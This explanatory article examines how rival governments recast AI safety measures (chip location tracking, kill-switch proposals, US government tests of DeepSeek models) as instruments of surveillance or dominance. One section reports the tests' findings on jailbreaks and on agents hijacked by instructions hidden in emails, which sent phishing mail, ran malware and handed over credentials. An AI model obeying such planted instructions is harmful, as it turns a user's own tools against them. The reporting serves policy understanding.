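# How rival governments portray AI safety proposals as instruments of domination

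## AI safety proposals and the charges made against them

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety proposals aim to stop advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. People may cause the harm, for instance criminals who use a model to break into computers, or the systems may cause it by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Many of these proposals affect more than one country. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI companies, and American firms design most of the best chips, so a rule made by either government tends to affect the other country.

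Rival governments often respond to AI safety proposals by reframing them, which here means saying that a proposal presented as a safety measure is a means of gaining power over others. They describe a plan to find smuggled chips as spying, and a call to slow down as a scheme to stay ahead. The description may be true, false or partly true, and the people who offer it may or may not believe it. Both the United States and China voice such suspicions. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that President Trump warned that any effort to regulate AI would help China, and that Beijing accused Washington of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

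### Tracking, testing and licensing

Most of the disputed proposals rely on one of three kinds of mechanism. All three can serve safety and national advantage at once.

Tracking compute means keeping account of the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, and few companies can make them, so a government can count chips far more easily than copies of a program. One technique, location verification, checks that a chip is in or near the place its owner declares. A server at a known site sends the chip a coded challenge, which the chip signs and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. A regulator worried about dangerous AI could use location records to learn where someone might be training a very powerful model.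 A government could use the same records to enforce a chip embargo against a rival, and American senators have this use in mind. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), their bills would have the Commerce Department track AI chips so that nobody diverts them to unauthorised regions.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. A tester might ask the model to find exploitable flaws in software, then record how often it succeeds and how often it refuses. Such tests give warning of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which a model could open new routes to severe harm. But a foreign government that saw the same result would also learn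 how strong a competitor's model was and where it failed. And a government that tests foreign models can publish the poor results to steer buyers towards its own companies.

Licensing requires anyone who wants to build, sell or make available a model or chip to get government permission first. Officials can use it to demand good security from buyers or refuse reckless ones. They can also refuse every buyer from a rival country, or grant permission in exchange for something they want. Governments have mostly licensed hardware, but in 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to a model, as the export control specialist Chris McGuire described on ChinaTalk.

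Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced models improve. Checking compliance would probably require all of these tools, so a pacing proposal would face the suspicions attached to each.

An engineer could not tell by examining the mechanism whether its purpose was safety or domination. Better evidence is who operates it, who is exempt from it, where the data go, and what the proposing government has said about its aims in other settings.

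### The five charges

The accusations against safety proposals sort into five, though a single speech often contains several.

- Espionage: the measure is a cover for collecting secrets. A chip that reports its location to an American company, the argument runs, could report other things about its owner.
- Remote control: the measure gives a foreigner power over equipment that someone else has bought. Chinese regulators summoned the American chip designer Nvidia in July 2025 over the risk of a backdoor, a hidden way past normal security, in its H20 chip.
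- Freezing a lead: the measure keeps those who are behind from catching up. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, told Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that AI governance should not become "a tool to lock in existing technological advantages".
- Unequal rules: the measure binds some countries and spares others. China's Commerce Ministry urged Washington in June 2026 to "stop discriminatory measures against China", in Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).
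- Exclusion from rule-making: a few countries write the rules and the rest must live with them. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 objected to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI.

Each charge requires different proof. Engineers can examine a chip for a backdoor, and the text of a rule shows whether it exempts its author's allies. The charge that a proposal freezes a country's lead in AI is harder to settle, because it concerns both effect and intent, and a sincere safety measure may still keep that country ahead.

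### The security dilemma

Suspicion of this kind can arise even when both sides act in good faith. The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for a problem that arises because no world government protects states from one another. When a state takes a step to make itself safer, its neighbour can see the new capability but not the motive, so it prudently assumes the worst and takes a step of its own. The first state now faces a stronger neighbour and feels less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and when states cannot tell a defensive step from an offensive one.

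AI fits the second condition well, because the same chips can train a model for hospitals or for an air force. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes moves that could form a spiral. Beijing set out in 2014 to build a complete domestic chip industry, and it pursues "military-civil fusion", the use of commercial advances for military ends. Washington cited both as reasons to restrict exports. Beijing retaliated with controls on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. Some observers argue that the American restrictions gave China further reason to make its own chips.

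However, the theory explains mutual fear only among states that want nothing but safety. If a government says openly that it wants to stay ahead, its rival has not misunderstood that aim.

### Chip export controls since October 2022

Beijing interprets American safety proposals in light of its experience with export controls, national rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of certain advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer products. It also limited the help that "U.S. persons" could give to some Chinese chip factories, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). Nvidia responded with slower chips that fell just under the thresholds. Commerce widened the rules in 2023 to cover them, and Nvidia designed the H20. In 2024 the department added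 high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and put 140 more Chinese organisations on its restricted list. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration rescinded it. The administration first required a licence for the H20 and then, in August 2025, approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. By then, according to GPS Daily's *The US-China chip war in dates*, Beijing was reportedly barring Chinese firms from buying it. In December Trump announced an agreement with President Xi Jinping on the more powerful H200. The following month Commerce began to review applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, as it had since 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026 Commerce tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS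 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

American officials have said plainly that the controls were partly meant to keep a lead. Three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he said, that was no longer enough, and the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The Congressional Research Service likewise lists two purposes: denying China military uses of the technology, and sustaining American leadership while slowing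 China's progress.

The charge of freezing a lead is largely true of the export controls, even if it leaves out the military reasons for them. Separate evidence is needed to show that it is also true of a later proposal to test models or slow their development, but a Chinese official would hear that proposal from the same government that made the speech. The approvals of 2025 and 2026 complicate the story, because a government that only wanted to hold China back would be unlikely to have opened the way to H200 sales. But some former American officials complained that Washington was now using national security decisions to bargain for trade concessions or revenue, which makes it harder to present any licence as purely a judgment about risk.

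### Standing Chinese phrases

Three expressions recur in Chinese responses.

Within a day of the first controls, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said they served to maintain American "technological hegemony" (科技霸权), in the translation by Reuters (2022); AP's *China lashes out at latest US export controls on chips* translates the phrase as "sci-tech hegemony". Chinese leaders had accused both superpowers of "hegemony" during the Cold War, and in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 China and the United States each disavowed seeking it in the Asia-Pacific region. The phrase "technological hegemony" links a licensing rule to that longer history of domination by great powers.

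Chinese officials have turned the American phrase "small yard, high fence" into a reproach. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks credited it to the former defence secretary Robert Gates in a 2018 essay, *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, which Majalla reprinted. They used it to argue for restraint, with strong protection for only a few technologies. Sullivan applied the phrase to the Biden administration's controls, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains it as cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance. The Chinese version (小院高墙) changes the fence to a wall and emphasises shutting others out. Xi told Biden in Lima in November 2024 that this was no way for a major country to behave. The reproach has some support, since the controls have expanded from certain chips and tools in 2022 to memory, design software and rented computing in third countries.

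The third phrase accuses Washington of overstretching the idea of national security to cover ordinary commerce. The Commerce Ministry's statement on the November 2026 rule, which the news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) printed in *美国限制远程获取先进半导体，商务部回应* (2026), uses 泛化国家安全概念, literally "generalising the concept of national security". In English, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) has "generalized", while Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) has "overstretched" in the Foreign Ministry's complaint about the same rule. CGTN's *China slams US ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry had used "overstretching" a month earlier about an American ban on tools from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Because the phrase fits a chip rule and a software ban equally well, it is little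 help in judging the merits of either. Beijing's own idea of national security is also broad, since the "holistic" concept that Xi announced in 2014 includes the economy, culture, and science and technology.

### How much weight a source carries

Reports that "China says" something often rest on a newspaper column. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) draws on the work of Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, whose rule is that a comment has as much authority as the institution that issues it. Leaders' speeches and formal ministry statements therefore rank highest. Editorials in People's Daily also rank high, because the paper belongs to the Communist Party's Central Committee and its editorials represent the paper as a whole.

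Other People's Daily commentaries need more careful interpretation. Those signed "Zhong Sheng", a pen name that sounds like "voice of China", seem to come from the paper's international staff. The scholar Michael Swaine at first called them "quasi-authoritative" but later reclassified them as a prominent kind of non-authoritative comment.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* places Xinhua, China's state news agency, in the top tier of media with People's Daily and the state broadcaster CCTV. Xinhua's reports of ministry briefings have the ministry's authority. Leaked censorship orders, which are hard to authenticate, sometimes require other outlets to run only Xinhua's copy on a sensitive subject, so its version is a good guide to what officials have approved.

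Yuyuan Tantian's official standing is harder to judge. The encyclopedia entry *Yuyuan Tantian* describes it as a social media account that CCTV set up in April 2019, during the trade war, and that at first posted as "a female PhD in economics". A CCTV executive confirmed the connection that August. The link to CCTV suggests that the account carries more weight than a commercial newspaper, but its posts do not commit any ministry to a position.

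Global Times, a mass-market paper under People's Daily, is less authoritative still, and Miller denied that anything in it was authoritative in a meaningful sense. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026, the Foreign Ministry deplored "fearmongering", while Global Times went further and saw a "Cold War playbook". Xin Qiang's remark about locking in advantages, which appeared in Global Times the same day as the ministry's comments, is one professor's opinion. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss nonetheless reads such pieces as signs of domestic pressure that the government has chosen to allow, and of how far acceptable debate extends.

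Russian state outlets mostly repeat the accusation rather than add evidence for it. Sputnik's *Beijing Slams New US Export Controls on Chinese Tech Companies* (2022) reported Mao Ning's briefing about the first chip controls. When the accusation appears in both Chinese and Russian media, both are reporting the same statement.

Even the most authoritative text shows what a government wants an audience, possibly a foreign one, to hear, and not necessarily what it believes. The Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* finds that the trade commentaries published under that name are aimed at winning over developing countries and isolating the United States. American texts require the same caution. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, announced the November 2026 rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence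 Technology* (2026), which mentions national security and promoting American technology worldwide in a single sentence. Private records would be the best evidence of what either government believes, but they rarely become public during a dispute. Without them, actions that require a government to sacrifice something are a better guide than its wording, though it may also make sacrifices for reasons it does not announce.

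## Chip tracking: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's H20

An export licence records where a buyer says a chip will go, but the Commerce Department cannot use it to determine where the chip is a year later. Smugglers exploit this by buying restricted chips through companies in third countries and shipping them on to China. In 2025 American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to have a feature that helps verify their location. Chinese regulators and state media described the idea as surveillance and remote control.

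### From the bills of May 2025 to the August commentaries

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 8, 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had been moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The department could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a companion *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) the same month, with the same clause on location.

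The Senate text does not mention AI safety. Its opening section lists national security, American competitiveness and the hope that AI worldwide will be built on American technology. It adds that foreign buyers could benefit, since Washington could relax its controls and approve larger shipments to its partners if tracking caught smugglers.

On July 23 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced AI chips out of "countries of concern" but placed no duty on Nvidia. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia over the H20. According to Tang (2025), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, the regulators cited unnamed American AI experts for the claim that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips.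 They also pointed to American lawmakers' call for tracking and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) likewise cites Foster's bill and the Action Plan as background. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

State media continued to criticize Nvidia and American chip policy through August. People's Daily called for "convincing security proofs" in a commentary headlined "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" (Macao News, *China demands security assurances from Nvidia over AI chip concerns*). Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that Nvidia chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor. It concluded that the H20 was "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", so consumers could choose not to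 buy it, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A week later, a Xinhua commentary said American chip policy showed "the instincts of a surveillance empire" (Zeng, 2025, *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*).

Only the summons committed a government body to a position, and the regulators who issued it did not publish any evidence of a backdoor.

### Xinhua's description and the text of the bill

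According to Zeng, the Chip Security Act would force manufacturers to embed location trackers in chips and "potentially allow remote disabling without user consent".

Zeng was roughly right about the trackers but made the requirement sound more physical than it was. The bill allowed software and firmware as well as hardware, so a manufacturer might have complied without adding a component to the chip.

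The bill did not require remote disabling, and the term "kill switch" does not appear in its text. However, the Commerce and Defense departments would have had a year to study further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could mean slowing them down or switching them off. If the Commerce Secretary found such a method appropriate, the department would have had to require it on exported chips within another two years, without a new vote in Congress. The study could also have considered mechanisms serving any foreign policy objective the Secretary thought appropriate, a much wider purpose than catching smugglers.

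So Zeng's "potentially" was fair. American journalists read the bill the same way. A news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* concluded that it "leaves the door open" to remote kill switches. But Zeng also wrote that lawmakers had been pushing for kill switches "for months" through the Act, presenting a possible result of a study as the purpose of the bill. Zeng did not mention that the clause concerned illicitly acquired chips, or that the study had to consider whether each method would create new vulnerabilities. The clause would not have covered a Chinese company that had bought its H20s legally, although the company would have had to trust Washington's judgment of what was illicit.

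The sponsors later closed most of this gap. CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a newer clause in its explainer *The Chip Security Act*. Under that clause, the law may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause denies the Commerce Department the power to demand a kill switch under this law, but it does not stop a manufacturer from building one or Congress from requiring one later. The group therefore overstates the clause's effect when it says that the bill forbids kill switches.

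### Locating a chip by signal delay

The timed, signed challenge has attracted more attention than any other method of location verification. It is usually called ping-based location verification, after the ping, an ordinary test of how quickly a computer on a network replies.

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key that can check the chip's signatures.
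2. A server at a known site, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. It now knows that this particular chip replied, and how long the exchange took.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

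Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and back, so

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, a signal in fibre, travelling at 200 km per millisecond, covers at most 2,000 km out and back, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and routers and the chip itself use up part of the time. If someone could send the signal by radio instead, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the limit would rise to about 1,500 km.

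If a server in Singapore received a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip could not be in mainland China, whose nearest point is nearly 2,000 km away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km from Singapore, would need at least about 45 milliseconds to reply over fibre. Its owner could add delays to make the chip look farther away, but could not make it look nearer, even with better equipment.

For the same reason, a slow reply does not prove that anyone has smuggled the chip. An honest owner's chip might take 60 milliseconds to reply over a congested connection, a delay consistent with a location in either Malaysia or China. Regulators can reduce doubtful cases by placing more landmarks near the approved data centres and combining their measurements, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Even then, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts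 the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal makes a 20-mile round trip in only a third of a millisecond. The method can therefore distinguish between most countries but not between neighbouring buildings.

A smuggler has two obvious ways to defeat the location check. If he can extract the chip's secret key, he can put it in another device near the landmark, which then answers for the chip. He can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The regulator would know something was wrong when the chip stopped responding, but an inspector would still have to find out why it had stopped.

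### Tracking, backdoors and kill switches

A ping that measures only response delay would be of little use for stealing trade secrets. It reveals which chip responded, when it was online and how far away it could have been, but not what program the chip is running, what data it is processing or what model it is training.

However, a register of many location pings would be useful to an intelligence service. If it showed thousands of chips near one city and named their users, a government could estimate how much computing power a foreign company has and where it keeps it. The study in the original bill also covered "workload verification", or checks on what a chip is doing. The charge of espionage is therefore stronger against the system that the bill would have allowed the Commerce Department to build than against a single ping, where it is weak.

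Unlike tracking, a backdoor is hidden and gives an intruder access to the device, perhaps to copy data or change instructions. A location check gives nobody that access if the manufacturer has disclosed it and it can only sign random numbers. A kill switch lets an outsider disable the device, and it need not be secret, since a contract could openly provide for one.

Engineers could turn a location check into a kill switch by adding a rule that the chip runs only if it has recently passed the check. Whoever operates the landmark servers used in the check could then stop the chip by refusing to respond. A buyer who accepts the location check would want to know who controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and whether an update could add such a rule.

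In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post rejecting built-in controls that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises his argument that phone-finding and remote-wipe functions are acceptable because they are optional software, which users can turn off and manufacturers can repair, whereas a flaw built into hardware is permanent. Reber cited the Clipper Chip as a warning. The American government promoted this encryption device in 1993 and would have had access to its keys, but researchers soon found flaws in it and the government abandoned it. Zeng quoted Reber approvingly in the Xinhua commentary, using the accused company's own argument against Washington.

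Some American critics went further than Nvidia and objected to compulsory tracking itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could compromise the systems the chips power. Any function that answers outside messages gives attackers something more to probe, but the size of the risk depends on the design, which the bill did not prescribe.

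### Evidence for and against the charge

The regulators' claim about the H20 combined tracking with remote disabling, and the evidence for the two is very different.

Later events supported much of the claim about tracking. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said the technology existed, which Nvidia had not confirmed in public. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", although Nvidia had released its own location software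 before the end of 2025. These events show that the Chinese regulators had a more realistic idea of what Nvidia could do than the industry's public statements suggested, but they don't show that the H20s on sale in China were secretly reporting their positions.

The public evidence for remote disabling consists of proposals. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how a chip could run at full speed only while it held a valid operating licence, which an authority might renew or withhold. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a lawmaker's proposal to combine location verification with "boot restrictions", which would prevent an unauthorised chip from starting up. Nvidia acknowledged that "some pundits and policymakers" wanted kill switches. Americans with influence on policy had therefore discussed the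 power that Beijing said it feared. But the Chinese regulators did not identify any circuit or code for shutting off an H20 from abroad, or any incident in which someone had done so. Yuyuan Tantian said only that a chip "could" be capable of this.

Press reports in August 2025 made the suspicion more plausible. According to Zeng's account, American authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips carried large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. The trackers showed that the American government was willing to conceal equipment in commercial hardware without telling the buyer, though they are not evidence about the design of the H20, because investigators had added them to selected shipments as separate devices.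 Chinese officials also knew of an older case. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described how the National Security Agency intercepted network equipment bound for foreign customers and installed surveillance devices in it.

Nvidia's denial does not settle the matter, since a company with billions of dollars of Chinese sales at stake would deny a backdoor whether or not one existed. Nvidia also could not easily have supplied the proof that People's Daily wanted. A customer can test a chip for known weaknesses, but no ordinary test can show that a device with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden function. A regulator who demands such proof can therefore keep rejecting a company's assurances indefinitely.

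The bill's American sponsors did little to make it look neutral. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that he wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military and added, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*). His statement supports the charge that the United States is trying to freeze its lead more than it supports any of the technical allegations. Just before the vote, DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warned that a government mandate would create the impression of growing American control over exported AI technology, even though companies might have good commercial reasons to verify chip locations voluntarily.

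### The bill and Nvidia's software in 2026

One redraft of the bill, held by the House Rules Committee, let regulators accept either periodic audits at the buyer's site or certificates from an American company in continuous control of the chips, instead of pings. In August 2025 Huizenga filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2025) that would have added a version with a one-year deadline to the annual defence bill, but location verification did not become law that year.

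Smuggling cases revived the effort. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and a week later the House committee advanced the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0. The committee's text kept the one-year deadline and let the Commerce Department choose among about four kinds of check. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who supports chip tracking, finds the text too lenient because it provides for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a company could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrived.

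An amendment of June 2026, also filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), began with an assessment of possible mechanisms and incentives for industry to adopt them. In July, news broke that senators would add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the Chinese embassy's spokesperson, Liu Chang, accusing Washington of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. His quoted remarks cover supply chains, free trade and the treatment of Chinese companies but do not mention backdoors, though one of the three bills had prompted the summons a year earlier.

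Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defence bill. Under the version Faisal describes, the Commerce Department would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 4, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

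Nvidia had meanwhile moved towards the sponsors' position. On November 30, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about chips reaching China, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and it already covered more than 100,000 chips. Bloomberg's reporters saw a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

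EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines signal delay with telemetry, the data that servers send about their own condition. Telemetry may show how hard a machine is working, so it gives foreign customers more reason to worry about espionage than delay measurements alone. However, Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) notes that Nvidia also offers the tool as an open-source project, which lets outsiders examine the code. The functions Nvidia has described do not include remote shut-off.

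The new requirement weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025, when it defended location software as something users could enable or disable. The neoclouds will not have that choice. Nvidia requires the tool only of providers outside the United States, so the charge of unequal rules is true on its face, although an American company's domestic data centre poses a smaller risk of smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a similar condition for Southeast Asian cloud firms that want official partner status. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules risked "vilifying an entire region", but that he would gladly install the software if it helped his customers get chips.

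### Domestic chips and Chinese purchasing rules

Beijing had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20 whether or not the chip had a backdoor. It has been building a domestic chip industry for more than a decade, and Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei. Regulators issued the summons about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, when Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more. Yuyuan Tantian's complaints that the chip was outdated and wasted energy had nothing to do with backdoors and would make sense only as advice to buy other chips. Industry experts said the security concerns would speed up the move to domestic chips, according to Macao News. In *Beijing preps national security countermeasures to US’ hawkish AI stance*, Albergotti (2025) saw the summons as Beijing showing that "two can play the national security game".

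Later purchasing rules fit this interpretation. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China, after officials concluded that domestic processors had become comparable. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. That order covered every foreign supplier, so an assurance from Nvidia about the H20 would not have changed it.

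Chinese officials could want to promote domestic chips and still sincerely fear that the United States might one day switch off their computers. That fear would be a good reason to buy chips designed elsewhere, and the American export bans had already shown that Washington was prepared to cut off supply. The purchasing rules suggest that the officials were more worried about dependence on American hardware in general than about a particular flaw in the H20.

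By December 2026, according to Faisal, Nvidia had stopped selling H200 chips under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced products. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. If Congress passes the package, the tracking rules will apply mostly to lawful buyers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

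## Model evaluations: US government tests of Chinese models

Americans can use Chinese AI despite chip rules. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the models. A foreign government can therefore test them without asking the developer. The US government has published such tests since 2025 and has used the results to warn buyers about insecure software and to promote American companies.

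### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the tests. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

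CAISI began with DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

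The largest performance gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model tested. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average to perform at a similar level, although DeepSeek had become famous for low costs.

CAISI also tested resistance to jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that bypass a model's rules. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

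Another test covered agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by reading a user's email and replying to it. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding an instruction in a message the agent will read. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than those built on leading American models. This result matters most to an ordinary buyer, because a hospital that lets an agent read its email needs to know whether a stranger can take control of the agent. But if the American models almost never followed the instructions, R1-0528 may have followed them rarely too, even at 12 times the rate.

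Finally, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and counted the answers that repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives it considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models gave four times as many such answers as the American models.

CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Its tests therefore could not show whether DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China.

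### How the Commerce Department announced the results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the press release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He treated DeepSeek's weak performance as evidence of danger, but a model that solves fewer hacking tasks is usually less dangerous if misused, and a higher price does not threaten security. Only the jailbreak and hijacking results, and arguably the political ones, support a warning about safety.

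The press release also noted that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which helps explain why the commerce secretary wanted to discourage buyers. Members of Congress quickly cited the evaluation to support a ban on DeepSeek, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). A Chinese official would have been right to complain that Washington's announcement used a safety test to sell American products, but that would not show that the test results were wrong.

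### Later tests

CAISI's later work is some evidence that its staff report what they find. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) reversed the earlier finding on cost and found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American competitor, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluation used plain language and made no claims of dominance.

The same evaluation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed item response theory from the study of school examinations. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and looks for the values that best fit the record of successes and failures, assuming that

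probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

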